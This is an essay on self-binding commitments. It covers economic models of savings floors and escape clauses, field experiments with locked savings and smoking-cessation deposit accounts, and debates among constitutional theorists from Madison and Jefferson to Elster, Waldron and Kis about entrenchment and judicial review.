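Their consumer divides a fixed sum between spending now, c, and spending later, k. Just before she decides, she learns how pressing her present needs are, measured by a number θ that averages 1. In advance, she wants to maximise the expected value of θU(c) + W(k), where U and W give the satisfaction from spending now and later. When the time comes, she maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1, as in Laibson's formula. Her earlier and later selves differ only in the weight they give to later spending.

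Nobody else can observe θ, so no bank can verify it, and she can't solve the problem by signing a contract that fixes the right amount for every level of need. She can only remove amounts from the list in advance and let her later self pick from what remains. She should remove nothing if she has no bias, and all but one amount if her needs never vary.

Between these extremes, Amador and colleagues proved that the best list always includes a minimum level of savings, provided that needs have an upper limit. Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. A later self with a θ of 1 wants to spend as much as an unbiased person with a θ of 1.25 (1/0.8). Needs of 1.25 do occur, so there is some reason to keep that amount available. A later self with a θ of 1.3 wants to spend as much as an unbiased person with a θ of over 1.6, which never occurs. Above a θ of 1.2,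 every later self wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify. Letting the neediest of them spend more than the others would only increase the overspending, so all of them should face the same limit.

The limit should start to bind below 1.2, because a lower limit also restrains people whose requests look reasonable but are inflated. The best threshold in this example is a θ of 1. Without a limit, someone at that threshold would spend the right amount for a need of 1.25, which is the average need of everyone at or above the threshold. The results below assume that she has 100 units to divide and that her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of spending.

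| Present need (θ) | Right amount to spend now | Amount spent with no rule | Amount spent with a savings floor of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 38 | 38 |
| 1 | 50 | 56 | 56 |
| 1.25 | 56 | 61 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 65 | 56 |

The floor does not constrain people with small needs, even though they overspend a little. It is right for someone with a need of 1.25 but too strict for someone with a need of 1.5, who spends 4 units less than she should. A stronger bias calls for a higher floor. If β were 0.5 in this example, the floor would rise to 50, and she would choose to save that much on her own only if she had the lowest need. Flexibility would then have no value, because her earlier self could learn too little about her needs from her wish to spend.

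A savings floor is always part of the best rule, but it is the whole of it only under a condition on how needs are distributed. Let F(θ) be the share of cases with needs up to θ, and f(θ) the density, which gives how common needs of about θ are. The condition is that

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must never fall as θ rises towards the threshold. In practice this means that greater needs must not become rarer too abruptly. With a β of 0.8, their density may fall by up to about 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in θ. Many common distributions meet the condition, and when the bias is small almost all do.

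To see why the condition matters, suppose the person also removes a range of middle amounts from the list. Those who would have chosen one of them must now spend either less, which the earlier self would prefer, or more, which the earlier self would consider worse. If larger needs in that range are much rarer than smaller ones, most people will be near the bottom of it and will spend less. Removing the range then does more good than harm, so a simple floor is no longer the best rule. It may even be best to offer some larger amounts only to people who throw part of their money away, since that discourages those whose needs are less pressing.

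The assumption that needs have an upper limit matters more to anyone applying the result. Amador and colleagues also consider a Pareto distribution, in which very large needs are rare but there is no upper limit. If very large needs are likely enough, complete flexibility is best, because no request is so large that it must be due to temptation. A strict limit makes most sense when people can say in advance that there could be no good reason to exceed it.

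The same mathematics applies to a constitution that limits public spending, if citizens value that spending but whoever is in office values it more. If the earlier condition also holds, a simple spending cap is the best rule.

### Exceptions that someone can check

A rule can be both strict and flexible if someone can check claims of need. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared study a chooser who knows more than the rule-maker but always leans towards doing too much. An audit can reveal what the chooser knows, at a cost. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause, which lets someone set the commitment aside under stated conditions. The chooser may do anything up to the limit, and if the limit is much too tight, she may ask for an audit and then do what the facts justify.

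In the ban-or-delay model, if the act has a 20 per cent chance of being right, the later chooser wants to take it 52 per cent of the time, made up of 20 per cent when it is right and 32 per cent when it is not. A ban with a perfectly accurate check would prevent all the expected losses of 6.4 and keep all the gains. It would be better than the delay if the burden of each check were less than about 7 units. The check would be worth less if it made mistakes or if applicants could pressure the official running it.

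In their work on fiscal rules, Halac and Yared point out that a constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every possible shock. The governments in their model lean towards spending now, like the consumer in Amador and colleagues' model, but the shocks they face persist from one period to the next.

### What happens when people bind themselves

These models leave open whether people choose suitable commitments in practice. Field experiments give a mixed answer.

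For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. Half of 4,001 clients, chosen at random, were to be offered an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Another quarter were to receive a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, and the rest were to receive neither. The bank made its offers and visits only to clients who had already completed a survey, and the researchers analysed the 1,777 who had. The locked account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was the only thing clients could gain from it.

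Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) accepted. Women whose survey answers showed more patience about the future than about the present were more likely to accept, as the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Men showed a similar but statistically insignificant pattern. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group that heard nothing, a difference equal to 81 per cent of clients' initial savings.

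The percentage sounds more impressive than the sum, which was worth about eight dollars, but the average includes the many clients who turned the account down. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that evaluates antipoverty programmes, adds that after twelve months only about half the clients had deposited money into their account, which did not oblige anyone to make deposits. Ashraf and colleagues also acknowledge that giving the savings a named purpose, such as Christmas or school fees, may itself have helped.

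The account had an escape clause much like the one in Halac and Yared's model. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but they had to produce a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from a local official. Nobody used the clause in the first six months, which suggests that the lock did little harm in that time, though the sums were small and the clients had all volunteered. Clients who chose a target amount could also have unlocked their savings by briefly borrowing the missing money from a friend, but Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that anyone did.

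A locked account removes an option, while a forfeitable deposit only makes it more expensive. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial in which smokers in the Philippines were offered a savings account called CARES. Those who accepted paid money in for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. According to the paper's summary, 11 per cent of smokers accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not, and the difference remained in surprise tests at twelve months.

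Three points is a substantial effect when only 11 per cent signed up. But J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network based at MIT, reports that 66 per cent of those who signed up failed to quit. They went on smoking and lost their deposits too. J-PAL adds that some clients had frequent visits from deposit collectors, and nobody knows how much of the effect was due to the visits. Other smokers in the trial received cards meant to help them manage cravings, which had no effect. Almost all of them took the cards, but a year later only about 5 per cent still used them. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

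Penalties that are too small can leave people worse off than a stronger commitment or no commitment would. If a smoker's deposit is too small to stop her, she loses the money and keeps smoking, while a larger deposit might have made her quit.

Choosing the right penalty therefore takes self-knowledge. The women with inconsistent preferences in the savings experiment seem to have had some, since they were more likely to want the lock. The smokers who lost their deposits may have had less, although a smoker could also expect to fail and still sign up because even a modest chance of quitting was worth the money. In the ban-or-delay model, people have to estimate t, their own chance of going wrong, and they may estimate it badly.

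People with bipolar disorder may have better evidence about themselves, because many have been through several episodes of illness. A self-binding directive is a document in which someone asks doctors to treat her during a future episode even if she refuses at the time.

A directive of this kind is strict only during an episode, when it overrides the person's refusal. She can revise or withdraw it while she is well. Someone else must therefore judge which state she is in, and a doctor who judges wrongly will either ignore the commitment when the patient needs it or enforce it when she is well and has changed her mind.

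## How can limits on a government widen what a people can choose?

A constitution limits the voters and legislators of a whole country, most of whom never asked for it, while a self-binding directive limits only the patient who writes it. Defenders of a constitution therefore need to explain what those voters and legislators get in return. The American political theorist Stephen Holmes gave an influential answer in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He starts with the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe's question of why a nation that bases its laws on consent would bind itself to an old agreement and deliberately make it hard to change.

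One traditional argument for constitutional limits is that majorities are dangerous. Holmes quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote in a 1943 case about compulsory flag salutes that a Bill of Rights was meant to place certain subjects beyond the reach of majorities. Holmes agrees that constitutions restrain majorities, but argues that many of the same rules also give them powers they would otherwise lack.

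### Rules that make decisions possible

Holmes compares constitutions to the rules of games and grammar, which make possible the activities they govern. Nobody could move a bishop before chess had rules, and a player who ignores them gains no extra moves, since she is no longer playing chess. A smoking ban, by contrast, restricts something people could already do. Grammar excludes many strings of words, but without it a speaker could say very little. In the same way, a voter choosing a president relies on earlier decisions about how many presidents there will be, who may vote and how officials count the ballots.

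In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* (2012), Holmes applies the point to majority rule. A crowd cannot adopt majority rule by a majority vote unless its members already accept that a majority may decide. Until they accept a rule for deciding, he argues, there is no will of the people for a constitution to thwart. He therefore thinks Ulysses is a poor model for a democratic people. Ulysses already commanded an obedient crew when he ordered the men to tie him up, but farmers scattered along a coast with no agreed way of deciding anything could not have given an order.

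This shows that a people needs some rules, but not that the rules must be hard to change. English grammar has changed a great deal over the centuries without a two-thirds vote. The philosopher János Kis supplies a further step in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009), a partial defence of Holmes. If the procedure were easy to revise, people who lost a vote could always challenge the result by demanding a procedure that suited them better. A group that had to settle how to decide before each decision might never get to the decision. (The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls this mere "procedural pre-decision", since agreeing on a procedure rules out no particular result, to which Kis replies that some procedures let good decisions through more often than others.)

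### Madison's reply to Jefferson

Holmes found an early version of his argument in a letter by James Madison, one of the main framers of the US Constitution. Thomas Jefferson had suggested to Madison in 1789 that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, so that the dead would not rule the living. Madison answered in February 1790 that this would make the living worse off.

Madison wrote that if a government had to end on a fixed date, the country might have no government at all while people argued over the next one, and each deadline would stir up factions. Property would lose value as the laws protecting it neared expiry. He also thought it fair for the living to inherit some debts, because they inherit what the debts paid for, such as improvements to the land or the defeat of an invader. His most searching point was that a majority can bind people who voted against it only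 because they have accepted, at least tacitly, that majorities may decide. If each generation had to approve its rules explicitly, it would have to approve majority rule too, which would require everyone's agreement.

Holmes concludes that an inherited framework frees people for other business. In *Gag Rules or The Politics of Omission* (1988), he similarly argues that a group can sometimes use its scarce resources better by avoiding a single issue that would otherwise take up everybody's attention.

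Most of Madison's objections, however, are to automatic expiry and do not support a supermajority requirement. A constitution that lasted until a simple majority replaced it would also leave no gap between governments. His worry about factions does apply to a constitution that is easy to amend, because parties would have a reason to fight over the framework in every session. How serious that is depends on the country. Israel still legislates on other things even though most of its basic laws are easy to change.

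Holmes also learned from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist who defended absolute monarchy. During France's religious wars, Bodin advised the king not to try to save souls or punish heretics, because such efforts failed and provoked rebellion. Richard St. John explains in a review of Holmes's book *Passions and Constraint* that Bodin recommended these limits because they were useful to the king, not out of moral scruple. A king who stayed out of theology would have more power over everything else. Holmes extends this advice to democracies in the book. He argues that by restricting officials' arbitrary powers, a liberal constitution can make a state better at concentrating on particular problems and mobilising resources to solve them.

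St. John thinks Holmes weakens a good argument by refusing to admit any real tension between constitutional limits and majority rule. Cristina Consani takes this criticism further in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy* (2015). She argues that if good results make a limit democratic, Holmes would have to call a monarchy democratic as long as it protected rights and welfare. Her objection is fair against a defence of limits that appeals only to results, but it has less force where the limit protects the voters' own power to decide.

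*Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* judges entrenched rules by what they contain, from democratic procedure and rights to cultural traditions and economic policy. We can test Holmes's argument on three kinds of provision. The first keeps decisions reversible, for example by guaranteeing regular elections, free speech and the right to oppose the government. The second sets up decision-making institutions, such as courts and a federal structure. The third fixes an outcome, such as a distribution of property, an official religion or a particular policy.

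### Rules that keep decisions reversible

Holmes thinks a majority has its own reasons to protect its critics. The majority may be making a mistake, and it is more likely to discover this if its opponents are free to say so. Its members may also change their minds, and then they will need a way to remove the people they elected.

He also argues that one generation can protect the choices of another. If generation B would be tempted to give up self-government, leaving generation C with none, generation A can protect C's choices by writing a constitution that restricts B. Consani notes that Holmes's constitution is meant to serve future aims that nobody yet knows. The framers are like Kreps's diner, who wanted a long menu for the same reason.

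Suppose a governing party can abolish competitive elections by ordinary law, there is a 5 per cent chance of this in each four-year term, and elections never return once abolished. After fourteen terms, or 56 years, voters will have about a 49 per cent chance of still being able to replace their government. If entrenching elections in the constitution lowers the risk to 1 per cent a term, that chance rises to about 87 per cent. Entrenchment formally denies every majority in those 56 years the option of ending elections, but because that option destroys most of the others, removing it makes many more outcomes reachable.

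Ordinary politics cannot easily repair damage of this sort, and the American legal scholar John Hart Ely based a theory of judicial review on that fact in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Ely thought that judges should usually leave policy to elected legislatures, because voters can throw out legislators whose policies they dislike. He thought judges should step in when that remedy is broken, such as when those in power block the channels of political change to stay there, or when a majority's representatives systematically disadvantage a minority that cannot defend itself in the legislature. Ely compared the judge to a referee, who intervenes when a team gains an unfair advantage and not when the wrong team scores.

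Tennessee's electoral districts fit the theory well. The state had not redrawn them since 1901, though people had been moving to the cities for decades, so by 1960 a rural vote counted for far more than an urban one. City voters could not vote the legislators out because their votes counted for too little, and legislators who owed their seats to the old map had little reason to change it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court allowed federal courts to hear the voters' complaint, and two years later it required both houses of every state legislature to have districts of roughly equal population. By stopping legislatures from keeping unequal districts, these decisions gave majorities of voters a power they had lacked.

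Laurence Tribe objected in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980) that judges cannot ensure that the political process is fair without making moral choices of their own. Burglars always lose in legislatures, for example, but nobody thinks the process has treated them unfairly. To decide that a legislature has treated a minority unfairly, a judge therefore needs a view about which differences between people justify different treatment.

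People can disagree in good faith even about the rules of political competition. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on candidates' campaign spending, reasoning that spending pays for political speech. Supporters of such limits say that unlimited spending lets rich donors drown out everyone else. Both sides want open elections, and a court that entrenches one side's view settles a question that voters might have wanted to revisit. Holmes's argument therefore gives very strong support for holding elections and allowing opposition, but weaker support for any detailed account of what fair elections require.

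### Rules that set up decision-making

Courts, legislatures and federal states give a people ways to act that it would not have as a crowd. Holmes regards the separation of powers partly as a division of labour, in which specialised bodies together do more than one body could. This argument shows that a country needs some structure, as a language needs some grammar, but it gives much less support to any particular structure.

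A rule that helps a people make decisions can also give some of them more power than others, as the US Senate shows. Each state has two senators, and the Constitution forbids any amendment that would deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. At the 2020 census, California had nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming. The Senate is useful for passing laws, but it would be just as useful with a different allocation of seats. The entrenched allocation gives small states a lasting advantage, so it does more than enable Californians to make decisions.

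In *Federalism, Liberalism, and the Separation of Loyalties* (2007), the political theorist Jacob Levy offers a better reason for entrenching a federal structure, which is that provinces can counterbalance the central government. People who feel loyal to a province may rally behind it when the centre oversteps its powers, but they would be unlikely to do so for a new administrative district. Levy thinks this purpose fits the design of real federations, which tend to have a few large provinces, often with strong identities, and constitutions that protect them from the centre. Many defenders of federalism like it because provinces compete for residents or because local governments know local needs, but Levy points out that these arguments would favour many small units with boundaries that are easy to redraw.

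On this view, the central government must not be able to abolish provincial governments at will, because they could then do little to check its power. Entrenching a federal structure protects choice less directly than guaranteeing elections does, by making it harder for one group to seize all the power. But it can also restrict choice. For decades, the autonomy of the American states protected governments in the South that kept most Black citizens from voting, and it took federal intervention to restore their vote. Whether a federal structure widens a people's choices depends on whether the centre or the provinces threaten those choices more, and framers have to guess this long in advance.

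### Rules that fix an outcome

Voters can usually get a mistaken policy repealed. If a legislature sets a tax too high, they can elect another to lower it. Entrenching a tax rate therefore gives later choices no protection beyond what elections already provide. Where an amendment needs a two-thirds vote, it also lets a minority of just over a third keep the rate in place. As with the forest, the less certain the framers are that a policy will stay right, the more harm entrenching it may do.

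Ely observed that American attempts to write substantive policies into the Constitution had mostly gone badly, citing mainly slavery and Prohibition. The framers made the clause protecting the importation of enslaved people unamendable until 1808. The clause removed an option from Congress and did nothing for the people it harmed. The Eighteenth Amendment, ratified in 1919, banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks. By 1933 the country wanted them back, and repealing the ban required another amendment.

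Holmes's argument about gag rules is the best defence of outcome rules within his theory. A constitution that keeps the state out of religion may allow Catholics and Protestants to cooperate on roads and schools, as Bodin hoped the French would. But silence on a subject usually favours those who benefit from the status quo. Between 1836 and 1844, the US House of Representatives set aside petitions against slavery without debating them. The rule spared the House a bitter quarrel for a while, but it harmed the enslaved and the citizens whose petitions it ignored.

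Two provisions on the same subject can differ in whether they fix an outcome or protect later choice. A constitution that establishes an official church fixes an outcome, while one that forbids any official church leaves believers free to convert or leave and stops a religious majority from using the state against its critics. A ban on slavery also protects later choice, although it resembles an outcome rule, because enslaved people lose nearly all of their later choices, including their vote. This makes it a much better candidate for entrenchment than a ban on alcohol, since a society that legalises drinking by mistake can reverse the decision with everyone still able to take part.

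Sorting rules by their effect on later choice would at least be less partisan than the usual practice. In *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, Holmes complains that American liberals want rigid limits on racist majorities but not on majorities that redistribute wealth, and that conservatives are no more consistent. Property rules are the hardest to sort this way. A constitutional ban on redistribution fixes an outcome that many voters may want to change, but if a government can take whatever it likes, nobody may be willing to invest in the country or lend to it.

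### Making a state's promises believable

The economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), and the legal scholar David Law retells it in *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (2005). In the seventeenth century, the kings of England and France needed huge sums to compete with each other. Since no law could bind them, they could refuse to pay their debts, and they often did. Charles I seized bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London. In 1672 Charles II suspended repayment of more than £1 million to pay for a war against the Dutch. Lenders therefore charged kings higher interest than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects.

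A king has a reason to pay his debts if he wants to borrow again, but North and Weingast argue that this motive fails when he needs it most. A ruler who may lose his throne in a war this year cares little about the interest rate he will face in ten years. His preferences change under pressure, like those of Ulysses's hungry crew, and lenders can foresee this.

The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and changed who could break the promise. From then on, only Parliament could authorise taxes and fund the Crown, and it represented commercial interests that did not want the government to seize property. Judges also gained secure tenure, which let them rule against the Crown. According to North and Weingast, government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million by 1720. Interest on new long-term loans fell from 14 per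 cent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. France, which made no comparable reform, could not raise money for war on the same scale, and its monarchy ended in bankruptcy and revolution.

If the account is right, the Crown could do far more after 1688 because it could no longer default at will. Holmes suggests that a government binds itself in this way partly to attract money from lenders.

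Later research complicates this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the government's borrowing costs remained high and volatile for some four decades after the Revolution, largely because of wars and political instability. If the promise had become reliable, lenders took a long time to recognize it. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, found no sign that 1688 had changed returns on land and other private investments, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure.

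In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), David Stasavage argues that the British government's credit depended on which party was in charge. Many of its creditors supported the Whigs, and borrowing became reliably cheap only after the Whigs had secured power for a long period. This helps answer Daryl Levinson's question in *Parchment and Politics* (2011) about what a political community has that corresponds to Ulysses's ropes. On Stasavage's account, Britain had a governing party whose supporters would lose money in a default. Parliamentary control enabled that party to keep the promise to repay, but it would also have enabled the party's opponents to break it.

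These findings weaken the claim that constitutional reform alone made British debt cheap. They don't undermine the more general claim that a government can borrow on better terms when those who would suffer from a default have the power to prevent it. But better terms did not necessarily widen the choices of the British people. Most adults could not vote, yet they paid for the debt through taxes on ordinary goods. The loans gave Parliament more options, but repaying them left later taxpayers with less money to use as they chose.

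### Too little commitment and too much

A constitution can also stop a government from making believable promises. Law argues that the settlement of 1688 moved the problem of unlimited power from the Crown to Parliament without solving it. Under the doctrine of parliamentary sovereignty, Parliament can make or repeal any law, so it cannot make a law that a later Parliament cannot repeal. Law wrote in 2005, for example, that British courts might require Parliament to state clearly that it wanted to leave the European Union, but would almost certainly accept the decision if it did. Parliament later repealed the statute that had taken Britain into Europe, and the country left in 2020.

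Even with a written constitution, a government may be unable to bind itself, because it cannot always give away the powers the constitution grants it. Holmes calls this a "self-destruction taboo". It protects later majorities from an earlier one that would give away their authority, but it also allows any later government to break earlier promises. Law adds that state and federal governments in the United States have some immunities from lawsuits that they cannot permanently waive. To that extent, they lack the privilege of being sued, which Schelling noted that corporations have.

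A government that cannot make convincing promises has a problem that Law calls undercommitment. Other scholars had written mostly about that danger, but he warns of the opposite one, overcommitment, in which a government binds itself more tightly or for longer than it needs to in order to be believed. For example, a lender needs to know that she will be repaid, but she does not need a guarantee that no tax will ever change, and such a guarantee would burden the state long after she had her money back.

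*United States Trust Company v. New Jersey* (1977) shows how hard it can be to tell a binding financial promise from a surrender of governing power. In 1962 New York and New Jersey promised people who bought bonds from their joint Port Authority that it would not use the revenues securing those bonds to subsidise passenger railways beyond a set limit. In 1974, after an oil crisis, both states repealed the promise to spend more on public transport. The Supreme Court struck down New Jersey's repeal by four votes to three. It said that a state cannot bargain away essential powers of government but can be held to a financial promise unless breaking it is reasonable and necessary. The majority observed that the need for better public transport was already well known in 1962, so the states could not claim to have been surprised. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought that the Court was letting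 one legislature bind the next on a question of public policy.

The majority's test works like an escape clause, with a judge checking whether the government may use it. Law thinks courts are well placed to hold governments to promises that others need to rely on and to release governments from commitments that would cripple them. But courts have no army or treasury of their own. Their power rests on a reputation for fair judgments that work in practice, and he warns that they risk this reputation each time they decide whether a government must keep its word.

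## Does a constitution bind its own makers or other people?

The Supreme Court held New Jersey's legislators of 1974 to a promise that an earlier legislature had made to bondholders in 1962. Saying that the state had bound itself makes this sound like one person keeping her word. Elster once wrote about constitutions this way, but he later changed his mind.

### Elster's second thoughts

In 1979 Elster suggested that regular elections could be how an electorate protects itself against its own impulsiveness. The general idea was already old. *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), by the philosopher Christina Rothwell, quotes the American politician John Stockton, who in 1871 called constitutions chains that men put on while sane so as not to kill themselves in a frenzy. The chapter on constitutions in Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) begins with a much earlier version by the philosopher Spinoza, who wrote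 that a king's fundamental laws are his permanent decrees. Ministers who refuse an order that breaks those laws are therefore obeying him, as the crew obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up.

Spinoza's comparison suits a king who wants to break his own laws, but an electorate usually votes at intervals that someone else set. In the same book, Elster withdrew his remark about elections and added, as Rothwell reports, that "no electorate ever did anything of the kind". Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, credits his change of mind to his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others."

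Elster came to think that a society differs from a person in two important ways. First, those who make a constitution may be binding others, such as a rival party they expect to win the next election, or citizens not yet born. Second, a constitution may have no power to bind at all. Ulysses had ropes and a crew to hold him, but the judges, soldiers and officials who enforce a constitution all belong to the society it is meant to restrain.

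Elster still finds Seip's remark too stark and leaves room for some real self-binding in politics. In 1791, for example, the members of France's Constituent Assembly barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature, though Robespierre, who proposed the rule, was also shutting out his rivals. Elster notes that even Ulysses bound others as well as himself, since he had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

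Seip was describing what politicians try to do, but a rule can be good for the people it binds whatever its makers wanted. A party that expects to lose power may entrench free speech only to protect its own newspapers. If the rule applies to every government, it will also restrain that party when it returns to office. A rule that permanently favours the same people, as equal representation in the US Senate favours small states, does not restrain them in this way.

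### Jefferson's nineteen years

Citizens not yet born are the hardest case, because they have no vote and no party to bargain for them. Jefferson thought nobody had the right to bind them. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, his letter of 6 September 1789, he starts from a principle he considers self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it and keep what it yields but do not own it.

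Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land reverts to society. His children or creditors can receive it only under society's laws, not by natural right, so he cannot himself oblige the next holder to pay his debts. If he could, he might use up several generations' income from the land in his own lifetime. Jefferson thinks that what is true of each person is true of all of them together. A society's laws can make an heir pay a dead man's debts, but only the law of nature governs relations between generations, which are to each other like independent nations.

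To work out how long a decision can last, Jefferson first imagines a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he sets the limit at the point when most adults alive at the time of the decision have died. He uses a table of ages at death by the French naturalist Buffon to describe a society with 23,994 births a year and 617,703 inhabitants. Of these, 348,417 are over 21, and half of those adults will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounds this up to 19 years.

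Jefferson gives the example of a French generation that borrows from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry". It promises the lenders nothing for nineteen years and then 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. (This is roughly what a lender would have to charge after such a wait to earn 5 per cent compound interest.) Jefferson thinks the next generation owes the Genoese nothing. He holds that every constitution and ordinary statute likewise expires after nineteen years, and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force, not of right.

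Jefferson anticipates the objection that people who can repeal a law are as free as if it had expired. He replies that repeal has to overcome unequal representation, factions, bribery and checks on new legislation. If laws expired, their supporters would have to renew them, instead of their opponents having to repeal them. His reply is even stronger against an entrenched rule, whose opponents may also need a supermajority.

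The principle limits how long a rule may last, but not how tightly a generation may bind itself. It would void a thirty-year-old statute that a simple majority could repeal, yet allow a clause that nobody could amend for nineteen years. It also allows limits that protect successors. Jefferson wanted France to declare in its new constitution that neither the legislature nor the nation could validly take on debts that it could not repay within nineteen years. That would have kept a living majority from taking on longer-term debts that it might well have wanted.

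Jefferson's principle also leaves some people bound by other people's decisions. The number of adults in his imaginary society stays constant, so by the time half the original adults have died, half of the living adults will have come of age since the law passed. Someone who turned 21 the day after the vote would have to wait until 40 for a say. Jefferson can accept this only because he thinks a majority may decide for everyone. Madison replied that the authority of majorities also rests on people's tacit acceptance of a rule they inherited.

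### Waldron's two objections

Jeremy Waldron would object to letting judges enforce a constitution against the legislature even if the country adopted it afresh every nineteen years, which could satisfy Jefferson. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron writes that recognising someone as a bearer of rights expresses some confidence in her moral capacities. He thinks it inconsistent to show people this confidence and then stop them from deciding questions about rights.

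*Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review of Waldron's book *Law and Disagreement*, summarizes his argument from disagreement. People who all support a right to free speech may still disagree about what it protects. People who disagree about justice have no shared method for settling the matter, as scientists do. Waldron concludes that even if there are right answers, a judge can only impose her own opinion of them. A legislature also imposes its decisions, but it gives citizens an equal share in making them, and a statute's supporters need claim only that they won the vote. He calls participation in such decisions the "right of rights", a phrase from the English writer William Cobbett.

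Waldron makes two main objections to comparing a constitution with Ulysses, both of which Kis sets out. Ulysses knows in advance that the song will cloud his judgement, so he has good reason to prefer the judgement he makes beforehand. But citizens who debate capital punishment in two different decades may be thinking clearly both times. The balance of opinion may have changed, and there is no reason to treat the earlier majority as the true voice of the people and the later one as irrational. Waldron accepts that real panics occur, but he thinks a rule that delays legislation would be enough to deal with them because they soon pass.

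His other objection is that the crew only have to carry out exact orders, while judges must decide what abstract constitutional rights require. Waldron (2006) begins an essay on judicial review with a 2003 case in which Massachusetts's highest court ruled that limiting marriage to a man and a woman violated rights in the state constitution. Nobody gave the courts an instruction about same-sex marriage when Massachusetts adopted that constitution in 1780, so the judges, even if they were right, were not following an order as the sailors were. They also disagreed, four to three, and settled the question by majority vote, as a legislature would.

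### Whether a procedure can deserve trust

Kis accepts both differences between Ulysses and a democracy but denies that they settle the question. He also accepts Waldron's assumption that citizens care about justice, provided that we assume the same of officials. He points out that the objections based on these differences apply equally to elected legislatures, which Waldron supports. Most representatives may vote for something that most citizens oppose, and representatives follow their own convictions, not exact instructions. Rousseau concluded that a people who let representatives make their laws had put themselves into servitude. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must explain how people can hand over a decision and still govern themselves.

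Kis's account relies on the idea that, even if citizens are never out of their minds, one way of deciding may be more likely than another to reach good decisions. He supports this by criticising a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely than not to be right, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 per cent of the time in a group of 1,001 voters, and about 98 per cent in a group of 10,001. The theorem therefore seems to favour deciding everything by referendum.

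But Kis doubts that voters stay equally accurate as their number grows. Understanding an issue takes as much effort in a large electorate as in a small one, but the chance that one vote will decide the result falls almost to zero. Voters then have little reason to inform themselves, and they may all err in the same direction. People who don't notice all the taxes they pay, for instance, tend to underestimate what public services cost. If each voter's chance of being right falls to 49 per cent, the majority in an electorate of 10,001 is right only about 2 per cent of the time. Representatives are paid to study public questions, can get expert advice at public expense, and cast votes that may decide the outcome. They also have to win support from groups unlike their own. Kis concludes that fully rational citizens have reason to bind themselves to decisions by an elected assembly.

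Waldron answers that people also disagree about how best to reason about rights. Some would trust those with a personal stake, some would trust scholars, and others think that academic subtlety only distorts clear thinking. Kis replies that we can assess a procedure without first agreeing on the right results, by looking at what the people who take part in it know and what they gain from finding out more.

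That is a good defence of legislatures, and Kis hopes it will also help to defend courts. The evidence for courts is more mixed. Judges have time to study a question and must listen to both sides, but they rarely need votes, and the need for votes was one reason Kis expected representatives to pay attention to people unlike themselves. Without it, judges may be slower to understand distant groups, or they may be fairer to a minority too small for politicians to need. The argument also concerns today's judges more than the people who wrote the text they apply, so a court could be an excellent place to decide a question even if the framers' views on it were worthless.

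Kis's approach reverses Waldron's point about the crew. Giving a decision to someone better placed to make it is useless if you then dictate the answer. Citizens do need some control over whoever decides, but Kis thinks they can have it without giving exact orders. They can vote out a representative, though usually not a judge. Canada lets legislatures overrule judges, as the philosopher Wil Waluchow describes in *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005). Under section 33 of its constitution, a legislature may pass a law that conflicts with certain rights, or with a court's view of them, but it must renew the override every five years.

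### The people's commitments and the judges' opinions

Waluchow finds "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor", though he rejects the idea that framers fixed the meaning of rights permanently. His title comes from a 1929 British ruling that described Canada's constitution as a living tree and held that women could sit in the country's Senate. He thinks judges should develop constitutional rights case by case, as they develop the common law. Citizens may support this because they recognise the limits of their own judgement and want someone less affected by those limits to review their decisions, even if they don't think they would otherwise prey on their neighbours.

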